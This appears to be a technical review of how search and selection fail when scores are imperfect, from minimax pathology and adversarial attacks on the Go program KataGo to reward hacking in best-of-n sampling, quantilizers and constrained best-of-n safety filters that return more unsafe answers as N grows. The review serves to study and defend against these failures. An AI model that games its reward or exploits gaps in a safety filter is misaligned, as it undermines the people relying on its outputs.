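Minimax is the classic search algorithm for two-player games. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores the positions it reaches, with higher scores better for the program. It then works backwards, giving each position where the program moves the highest score among its successors and each position where the opponent moves the lowest.

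Suppose that the score can only be "won" or "lost", that it is wrong for 10% of positions, and that the errors are independent. The program can choose between two positions, so it is winning if at least one of them is won.

- **Both are lost:** The program misjudges the choice as won if it misjudges either position, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.
- **One is won:** It misjudges the choice as lost only if it gets the won position wrong and the lost one right, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time.
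- **Both are won:** It has to get both wrong, which happens 1% of the time.

The same figures apply when the opponent moves, with "won" and "lost" swapped. So errors can grow or shrink, depending on which case is more common. The table shows how often the program rates a won position above a lost one in two extreme games with two moves per position. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Moves searched beyond the two positions | A winning player has exactly one winning move | Both of a winning player's moves win |
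|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 64% | over 99.9% |

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found a decline of this kind in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The players start with a board on which each square holds a 1 with probability 0.382 and a 0 otherwise. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. The natural score is the number of 1s on the remaining board.

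Nau calculated how often minimax picks the right move when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves to go, it is right 58.8% of the time when it looks one move ahead, 53.8% when it looks ten ahead, and 50.1% when it looks thirteen ahead. Accuracy drops across these depths even though the score becomes much more reliable near the end of the game. With three moves to go, looking one move ahead is right 94.7% of the time. Minimax is always right if it looks fourteen moves ahead with 15 to go, because it can then work out the result.

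Nau then changed only the way the board is filled. Every move gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square holds a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. As a result, positions that share most of their history have similar prospects. In simulations with 14 moves left, the search chose the right move 87.7% of the time at depth 1 and 97.3% of the time at depth 10.

### Why chess mostly escapes

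Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared several artificial games to find out what drives the effect. As Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) summarise in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, pathology was strongest under three conditions:

- Each position offers many moves.
- Nearby positions have little similarity in value.
- The score is coarse, meaning that it has few possible values.

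*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains the first and last of these. Minimax removes very high and very low values as it works backwards, and faster when there are more moves to choose from. If the score has only a few possible values, just two are left after several levels, as in the won-or-lost example.

Chess offers many moves, but it mostly avoids the other two conditions. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, and chess scores have many possible values. A program with a fine-grained score is unlikely to mistake a clearly lost position for a won one. Luštrek's model with real-number values showed no pathology, even without added similarity between neighbouring positions.

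Another reason, Pearl suggested, is that chess games can end early. A checkmate has an exact value, and a deeper search finds more checkmates. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) tested this idea on Pearl's game by adding a rule to the score that recognises some forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s. The new score removed the pathology in every setting where the simple count of 1s had produced it.

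Some real games have situations where deeper search does worse. Nau and colleagues found them in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the single-player 8-puzzle. Luštrek also found that deeper search often did slightly worse in route-finding on computer-game maps. The agents there searched d steps ahead only once every d steps, so agents with shorter horizons planned more often, which partly made up for their weaker searches.

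In Luštrek's artificial single-agent problems, the most important protection against deeper search making decisions worse was an estimated total cost that never fell along a path. Consistent heuristics have this property, but learned ones may not.

### The worst case of Monte Carlo tree search

UCT, the common rule for Monte Carlo tree search, averages the results below each move. With enough visits it always identifies the best move, but *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that this can take an extremely long time.

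Their example is a chain of D steps. At each step the agent can stop and take a reward or continue. If D is 10, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, stopping after one step gives 0.8, and so on down to 0. Only an agent that continues all ten times gets the reward of 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, the rewards it finds are higher the earlier the agent stops.

UCT's visits to a branch that looks worse grow only with the logarithm of the visits to its parent. The best ending lies behind a series of such branches, so the number of visits shrinks to roughly its logarithm at each one. To reach the end, the search needs enough visits that at least one is left after all those logarithms. Coquelin and Munos put the worst case at D − 1 nested exponentials. Starting from 1, three nested exponentials give about 3.8 million, and four give a number with more than a million digits.

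In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024), Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the proof and extended the argument to the search used by AlphaGo, AlphaZero and similar programs. The worst case for that search has two nested exponentials, which is much better than UCT's but still hopeless for a long chain. Orseau and Munos also note that the bounds don't apply to a search that never visits a finished ending twice. If a problem has no randomness, a builder can therefore avoid this particular trap by marking endings the search has already seen.

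Such a search is stuck in this report's sense, because its own score ranks the far end highest. A learned value function helps if it predicts the final reward from the start of the chain. If it has learned only from the early rewards, it also steers the search the wrong way. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses the same chain to compare its own method with Monte Carlo tree search, but warns that such examples don't show which method is better in general.

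### Shallow traps in chess

A tree search can also miss a forced loss only a few moves away. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position, reached by a player's mistake, from which the opponent can force a win in k moves. A minimax search that looks k + 1 moves ahead always detects the trap.

They looked for such traps in 200 grandmaster games. After 47 moves, counting both sides, roughly 12% of the positions offered a move into a trap of level 5 or less. In 200 games where a third of the moves were random, as many as 15% of the positions at that stage did. They didn't count traps in Go, but argued that they must be very rare because the winner depends on territory across the whole board. In chess, the loss of one piece, the king, decides the game.

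The researchers then gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax would need to find the trap. The values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a move into a trap should have a value near −1. Each row shows one board.

| Level of the trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
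| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT still gave the trap a lower value than its top-ranked move, but the difference was tiny at levels 5 and 7. When the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it identified the level-3 trap. The value of the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and UCT found the level-7 win only in some runs.

UCT can miss the early endings that make deep minimax more reliable, in large part because it averages results. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins and the others leave the game even. After one visit to each reply, the average is only −0.03, even if the search has scored every reply correctly. The average approaches −1, the score for a loss, only after most visits have gone to the winning reply.

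A better score reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), the same researchers replaced UCT's random play with the score from the chess program GNU Chess. With 1,000 iterations, this version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000 iterations. But even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as minimax looking two moves ahead.

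Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Leela Chess Zero, which combines tree search with a trained neural network, has since won a major computer-chess cup, in 2023. The earlier results therefore show only that tree search needs a score that can direct it to a dangerous reply, not that it is unsuited to chess.

### When more tree search makes decisions worse

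Lookahead pathology means choosing worse with a larger search budget, so an agent that misses a trap at every budget plays poorly but doesn't show the pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT can show it in artificial games. In these games, a player in a winning position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with probability γ, the "critical rate". When γ is 0, every move wins, and when γ is 1, only one does.

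This rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the real chess positions sampled, as estimated with the chess program Stockfish. After 36 moves, the rate was close to either 0 or 1 in most positions, so a chess game can pass through both forgiving and unforgiving stretches.

For the main experiment, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew scores from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost positions. They then divided the accuracy at each budget by the accuracy at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 means the extra search lowered accuracy.

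| Critical rate | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pathology at every setting of the other factors |
| 0.9 | Pathology mainly with many moves per position and strong exploration |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

They also proved that when γ is 1, UCT can become pathological even if the score is always right. This happens when the exploration constant is so large that UCT visits every branch about equally. With two moves per position, all the positions one step below the winning move are won, compared with half of those below the losing move. Two steps down, 50% and 25% are won, and five steps down, 69% and 66%. The difference halves at every step, so including more distant positions in the average makes the two moves harder to tell apart.

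Coquelin and Munos proposed exploring deep branches more to remedy UCT's slow worst case, but too much exploration can cause pathology, so no single exploration constant is safe for every problem.

Minimax was pathological in these games too, at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so having many possible score values is not enough to prevent the pathology. But the scores were drawn separately for each position, while a real program tends to give similar scores to similar positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows this pathology in real games.

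### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Errors that similar positions share cause a different problem. In the example with a 10% error rate, suppose the score is either correct for every position below a move or wrong for all of them. The search then misjudges a choice between two lost positions 10% of the time instead of 19%, and a choice between two won positions 10% of the time instead of 1%. Deeper search doesn't increase the error rate, but it can't correct the errors until it gets past the misjudged positions.

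KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, has a blind spot of this kind. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search and a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

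Wang and colleagues' first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. They blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the protected version. This one learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo at every search budget they tried, measured in visits (passes of the tree search).

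| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the version with the rule against early passing, and the last two are for the ordinary version, which lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. That many visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and ten million take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The difference between 82% and 72% is only a little more than one standard error, but the fall from 97.3% is clear. More search did help KataGo, so this isn't lookahead pathology, but the improvement was far too slow.

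KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it lost, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Until its search reached the capture, KataGo misjudged nearly every position it examined in the same way. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without help from a computer, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

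### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the new network, and the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against every defended program.

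| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring strategy. People see little difference between the variants and can defend against them easily, but the networks' defences didn't carry over from one variant to the next. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

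The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the nine-round version was weaker than the original KataGo, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Attacks usually took less computation than defences. Training the attackers in the first three rows took between 9% and 26% of the computation that had gone into the programs they beat.

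Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers was stronger than a similar-sized convolutional network and resisted the ring positions better, but was still vulnerable to some of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a whole population of opponents.

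### The test to run

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before using a tree search. A builder should make one plot for ordinary cases and another for hard ones. Hard cases can include positions where only one move works, the starting points of the agent's past failures, and cases found by another program that tries to make the agent fail.

The builder should test a wide range of budgets, for example by multiplying the budget by ten each time, and keep the score and all other settings fixed. If success falls as the budget grows, the agent has lookahead pathology, and the builder can cap the depth or try less exploration. If success rises on ordinary cases but stays almost flat on hard ones, the score probably has a blind spot, and the builder needs to change the score or its training data.

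For games, Tseng and colleagues judge whether a curve is too flat by having the agent play with a growing search budget, first against a copy of itself with a fixed budget and then against the attacker. If its win rate rises much more slowly against the attacker than against the copy, extra search isn't correcting its mistakes efficiently. None of their defended programs passed this test against the strongest attackers.

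In a minimax search, the builder should compare odd and even depths separately, because accuracy can follow a different trend in each group. In Nau's 15-move game, accuracy was 54.0% at depth 11, 55.5% at depth 12 and 50.1% at depth 13. Someone who tested only depths 11 and 12 would have concluded that deeper search helped.

The test also needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 500 cases and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Hard cases need their own sample of this size, because a large drop in success on them may barely change the overall average. If they make up 1% of the test set and success on them falls from 60% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

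## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect score

Plots of true value against search budget show when a larger budget starts to make results worse. A builder also needs to know which errors in the score cause this and which selection rules limit it. The simplest case is an agent that draws n complete options and picks one by its score. In this section, higher is better for both scores and true values.

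### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the agent picks the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. With 100 such options, the highest score averages 2.51, but the true value of the option the agent picks is still 0.

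Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It doesn't require the options to be equally good. Let b be the option with the highest true value. The top score is always at least as high as b's score, and b's score equals its true value on average, so the top score is on average at least b's true value. The option the agent picks can't be worth more than b, so the top score is on average at least as high as the true value of that option.

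The gap shrinks when the options differ more. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The agent picks the best option 73%, 92% and 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the first figure at 0.22, so the effect is larger than its early readers would have thought.)

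The remedy is to pull each score towards the average. If true values have mean m and variance σ², and errors have variance τ², the best estimate of an option's true value is

$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\text{score} - m)$$

for normally distributed values and errors. With a mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, the builder halves every score. The best of 100 options then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77, which is what the halved score predicts. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate m and σ² from the options themselves.

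Halving every score leaves the same option in first place. The correction matters when the agent has to decide whether the best option is worth carrying out, or when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, but a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.5, so the order reverses.

Selection still helps here. A random option is worth 0 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth 1.77, half its score. With errors of this kind, adding options never lowers the average true value of the one selected, so the optimizer's curse alone can't explain why true value falls in best-of-n.

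### Errors that make selection harmful

True value falls when the highest scores belong to bad options. For example, the options could stay the same except that each draw has a 1% chance of being a faulty option with a score of 5 and a true value of −5.

| Options drawn | Average score of the pick | Average true value | True value without faulty options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
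| 7 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4.5 | −2.4 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | −3.6 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.72 |

With 10 options, the agent encounters a faulty one 10% of the time, and the gain from choosing among the others outweighs the loss. With 100 options, it encounters one 63% of the time and nearly always picks it. The true value of the agent's choice is highest with seven options, and between 26 and roughly 5,000 options the agent would do better picking at random.

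The true value is lowest, about −4.3, at around 400 options, and has recovered by the last row. An ordinary option scores above 5 about once in 5,000 draws, so with 10,000 options the agent usually finds one that outscores every faulty option.

Shrinking the scores doesn't help, because a faulty option stays at the top of the ranking. The problem is also hard to detect from the average error, because the faulty options raise the mean squared error of the scores only from 1 to about 2, which a builder could easily mistake for a bit more ordinary noise.

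### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues study selection rules with one adjustable setting, such as the n in best-of-n. Raising the setting must increase the average score and shift the agent's choices farther from what the model would produce in a single draw. They measure this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − 1 + 1/n, or 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. The hacking threshold is the setting beyond which true value falls even though the average score keeps rising.

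To analyse the threshold, they replace each score by its rank u, the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. The ranks of single draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks an answer of rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so if r(u) is the average true value at rank u, the average true value of the pick is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Their theorem says that f either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. It assumes that:

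- No two answers have the same score.
- A higher setting shifts probability towards higher ranks. For any two settings, the ratio of the densities must rise with u.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting also rises with u.
- True values are bounded.

Best-of-n meets the conditions on the density. The theorem allows four curves, which Khalaf and colleagues distinguish by how true value changes with rank at the two ends of the scale.

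| Curve as selection gets stronger | True value among the lowest-ranked answers | True value among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Reward hacking: rises, then falls | Rises | Falls |
| "Reward grokking": falls, then rises | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

In one of their examples, an answer's true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its score percentile written as a fraction, and values are scaled so that the maximum is 1. True value peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. Choosing the highest-scoring sample gives an average true value of 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

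*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out two of the other cases exactly for a small set of possible outputs. With one faulty score, gradually shifting probability towards high-scoring outputs first raised true value from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. With another, both this method and best-of-n lowered true value from the start, so a builder with that kind of score should not use it to select outputs.

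The theorem is too strong as stated. In the table of faulty options, true value peaks at 7 draws, falls until about 400, then rises again, so the curve changes direction twice. Capping the true values and slightly separating the tied scores would make the example meet every condition of the theorem, and the curve would still change direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the setting. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. Here it changes direction twice, because true value rises with rank, drops at the faulty options and is high again above them. The four curves are therefore common cases rather than a complete list, and a builder who has found one peak can't rule out another.

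### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The probability of picking answer i is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where r_i is its score. When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

How often the agent picks a faulty option depends on whether r_i is the raw score or the rank. Suppose one of 100 options is faulty and has a score of 5. With raw scores and λ = 1, the agent picks it more than a third of the time, and if its score were 10, about 99% of the time. With ranks between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, the agent picks the top option just under 10% of the time, however extreme its score. The theory of Khalaf and colleagues assumes evenly spread scores, which in practice means ranks.

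Best-of-Poisson, their own proposal, is best-of-n with a random number of samples. The agent draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and takes the best of that many answers. This closely approximates the distribution that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence, differing by at most 0.007 in KL divergence at equal average score. Computing that ideal distribution for a language model would take far too much computation, whereas best-of-Poisson needs only a single setting, μ. But it is no safer than best-of-n for the same average number of samples. With an average of 100 samples, the agent encounters a faulty option 63% of the time, the same as with best-of-100.

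Khattar and colleagues found what they call a modest benefit from using soft best-of-n with robots. They tried it on all 60 of their simulated cases, with 75 candidates and four values of the setting. No single value was best for both safe task completion and constraint violations under every type of error they had added.

### Finding the threshold

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers for which the builder knows both the score and the true value. The true value can come from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. For best-of-n the steps are:

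1. Convert the scores to ranks.
2. Estimate from the sample how the average true value changes as n increases.
3. Find the n at which this change is zero, by solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

4. Round n to the nearest whole number.

In the example with u¹²(1 − u), the solution is 12.49, so the procedure returns 12. Best-of-Poisson has a similar equation. For soft best-of-n, the builder looks for the λ at which rank and true value are no longer correlated among the answers the rule picks. This is harder because the theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and the estimates can be numerically unstable.

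The sample must be large enough to include the errors that matter. If 1% of options are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the procedure would then give a far larger n than is safe. The builder needs 299 options for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With enough data, the builder can also correct the scores directly by replacing each one with the average true value of options with similar scores. In the example, this would move the faulty options to the bottom of the ranking. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also relies on a small calibration sample, which it uses to set the weights for combining several models.

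Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods in two experiments. In the first, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers treated a reward model's ratings as the true values and used the same ratings as the score, but with the order of the top answers reversed. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did 10% better than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. This shows that the method works on the type of error it was designed for.

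The second experiment used errors that arose in training. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true value, and the researchers trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In half of the training sets, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small models produced a rise and fall in true value, some an immediate decline, and a few a late recovery. The rise and fall was clearest with flipped labels and little training data.

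With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n reached the same peak true value as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. Its advantage is that drawing too many samples does little harm. If a builder can find the right n, ordinary best-of-n gives the same true value with fewer samples. The "true" value in this experiment was a model's rating, so the experiment didn't measure how people would judge the answers.

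### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n can't return any particular answer more than n times as often as a single draw would. This limits the damage from rare errors when n is small and explains why it grows with n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn the idea into a bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on the model's ordinary answers, R the largest possible reward, and C a number that is small if the model often writes good answers anyway. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall in true value compared with a good policy is at most

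$$R\,\frac{C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the agent is more likely to have drawn a good answer, but the second rises because it is also more likely to have drawn a bad one that the score overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that, because N controls both terms, best-of-n does worse than necessary in some cases, even with the ideal N. If training cuts ε to an eighth of its value, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n falls only to a quarter, while that of the best possible method would fall to an eighth.

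Their alternative separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. The agent draws N answers and gives each one the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where β sets the degree of caution. (Here λ is a cut-off, unlike the λ in soft best-of-n.) The program chooses λ so that the weights average 1, then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and β is 2. The cut-off is then 1, the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and the top answer has a 62.5% chance. The rule is called pessimistic because it penalises choices that depart far from the model's usual answers, where the score is least reliable.

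With the right β, the method's guarantee has the best possible dependence on ε and doesn't weaken as N grows. But the right β depends on C and ε, which the builder usually doesn't know, so β needs calibration too.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on school mathematics problems, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer. Each figure is uncertain by about one point.

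| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model and reduced accuracy little or not at all with the two best. But the comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case and kept N at 8,192. With the OASST reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy at first, so a smaller N would have avoided at least part of the loss. The researchers also point out that many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant, and that under their theory best-of-n should be nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

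Later papers question whether this much caution is necessary. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that the method rejects better answers that are slightly unusual, and proposes a different form of pessimism whose results kept improving as N grew in its tests. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), ordinary best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal if the aim is to win as many comparisons with other answers as possible, rather than to maximise average reward. Even with that aim, best-of-N can be hacked when N is too large, and the paper gives a variant that avoids this problem.

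### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The options come from a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

Picking from the top 10% makes any option at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If 1% of options are faulty, the agent therefore picks a faulty one at most 10% of the time, no matter how high its score. The same limit applies to costs that the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for the top 10%, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on cost.

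The limit gives less protection when disasters are more common in the base distribution. If one draw in twenty is disastrous, disasters could make up half of the top 10%. Repeated use also weakens the limit. An agent that picks each of five successive actions from the top 10% can make a particular sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a planning agent should apply the rule to whole plans. The cross-entropy planner described earlier also keeps the best 10% of its candidates, but it repeats this 30 times, drawing from a new distribution each time, so no comparable limit applies. Stopping such a planner early restores some of the protection, and scoring plans with an ensemble of world models can too.

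Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an option. If the score can underrate options without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either imitating the base distribution or optimising fully has a better guarantee than quantilization. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

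Carey also trained agents on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. One task rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop forward, and an agent that fully optimised the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than full optimisation on all three tasks. On the hopping task, the strictest quantilizer, which imitated only the top 1% of demonstrations, also did much better than an agent that imitated all of them. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even though one was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The trained networks only approximate the quantilizer rule, which may explain part of the difference.

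### The price of caution

The running example shows how much each rule loses when the score is sound. The first column gives results when no options are faulty, and the second when 1% are.

| Rule | True value, sound score | True value, 1% faulty | Faulty option picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random option | 0 | −0.05 | 1% |
| Best of 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 62% |
| Soft best-of-100 on ranks, λ = 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |
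| Pessimistic selection from 100, β = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10% |

All the cautious rules give up between a third and a half of the gain from best-of-100, but they avoid a large loss if the score is faulty. Best-of-10 does about as well as the others with a tenth of the samples, so a builder who suspects rare, severe errors can just draw fewer samples. The quantilizer is slightly better in both columns but needs 100 samples to identify its top ten.

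The ranking of the cautious rules depends on the example and on their settings. Of the three rules that draw 100 samples, the pessimistic rule does worst, partly because its weights grow with the raw score and the faulty options have extreme scores. If the faulty options scored only slightly above the rest, the pessimistic rule would pick them less often, while the quantilizer would pick them just as often.

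### Adding a safety filter

Many systems use two scores. They draw N answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the returned answer can become more likely to be unsafe as N grows.

The filter inevitably lets some unsafe answers through, which the paper calls contamination. The reward model may then score those answers above the safe ones, which the paper calls amplification. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500. The unsafe answers that pass the filter are like the faulty options in the earlier example.

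Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest can favour unsafe answers even if they score lower on average. In a simulation, 39% of draws were safe and passed a filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe ones. The share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the share near its starting level.

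Wachi and colleagues then tested language models on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a separate classifier judged which were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same for both, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the answers that had passed. In 1.6% of cases at N = 256, every answer that passed was unsafe, so no reward model could have picked a safe one.

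A pessimistic version of the selection rule limited the increase with Beaver. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Skywork tended to rank safe answers first, so a rule that followed it less closely lost some of that benefit. A pessimistic rule can therefore reduce safety as well as quality when the reward model is sound.

To find out which of these cases applies, the builder has to label the highest-reward answers that pass the filter and check whether a larger share of them is unsafe than of all the answers that pass. The filter's average accuracy doesn't show this. The test and the bounds above assume that the system draws its answers independently. A search that uses ratings of partial solutions to decide what to generate next may amplify the filter's mistakes more, but Wachi and colleagues didn't measure this.

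## Testing and repairing planners that use a learned world model

The selection rules above draw every option from one fixed distribution. A planner with a learned world model keeps drawing new candidate plans near the ones that scored best, so it can concentrate on plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Most scores in this section are costs, so lower is better, but higher is better when the score is a predicted reward or value.

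### How the planner searches

In the door task, Wall, an agent has to move between two rooms. The planner is the cross-entropy method, again with 300 candidates and 30 elites in each of 30 iterations. Each candidate is a sequence of 25 actions. The published world model DINO-WM starts from the embedding of the current image and predicts the embedding after every five actions, building each prediction on the previous one. The predicted cost is the distance between the last predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal picture.

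One plan takes 45,000 predictions. A candidate can have a low predicted cost because it leads to the goal or because the model underestimates its cost. The planner selects both kinds as elites and draws more candidates like them in the next iteration.

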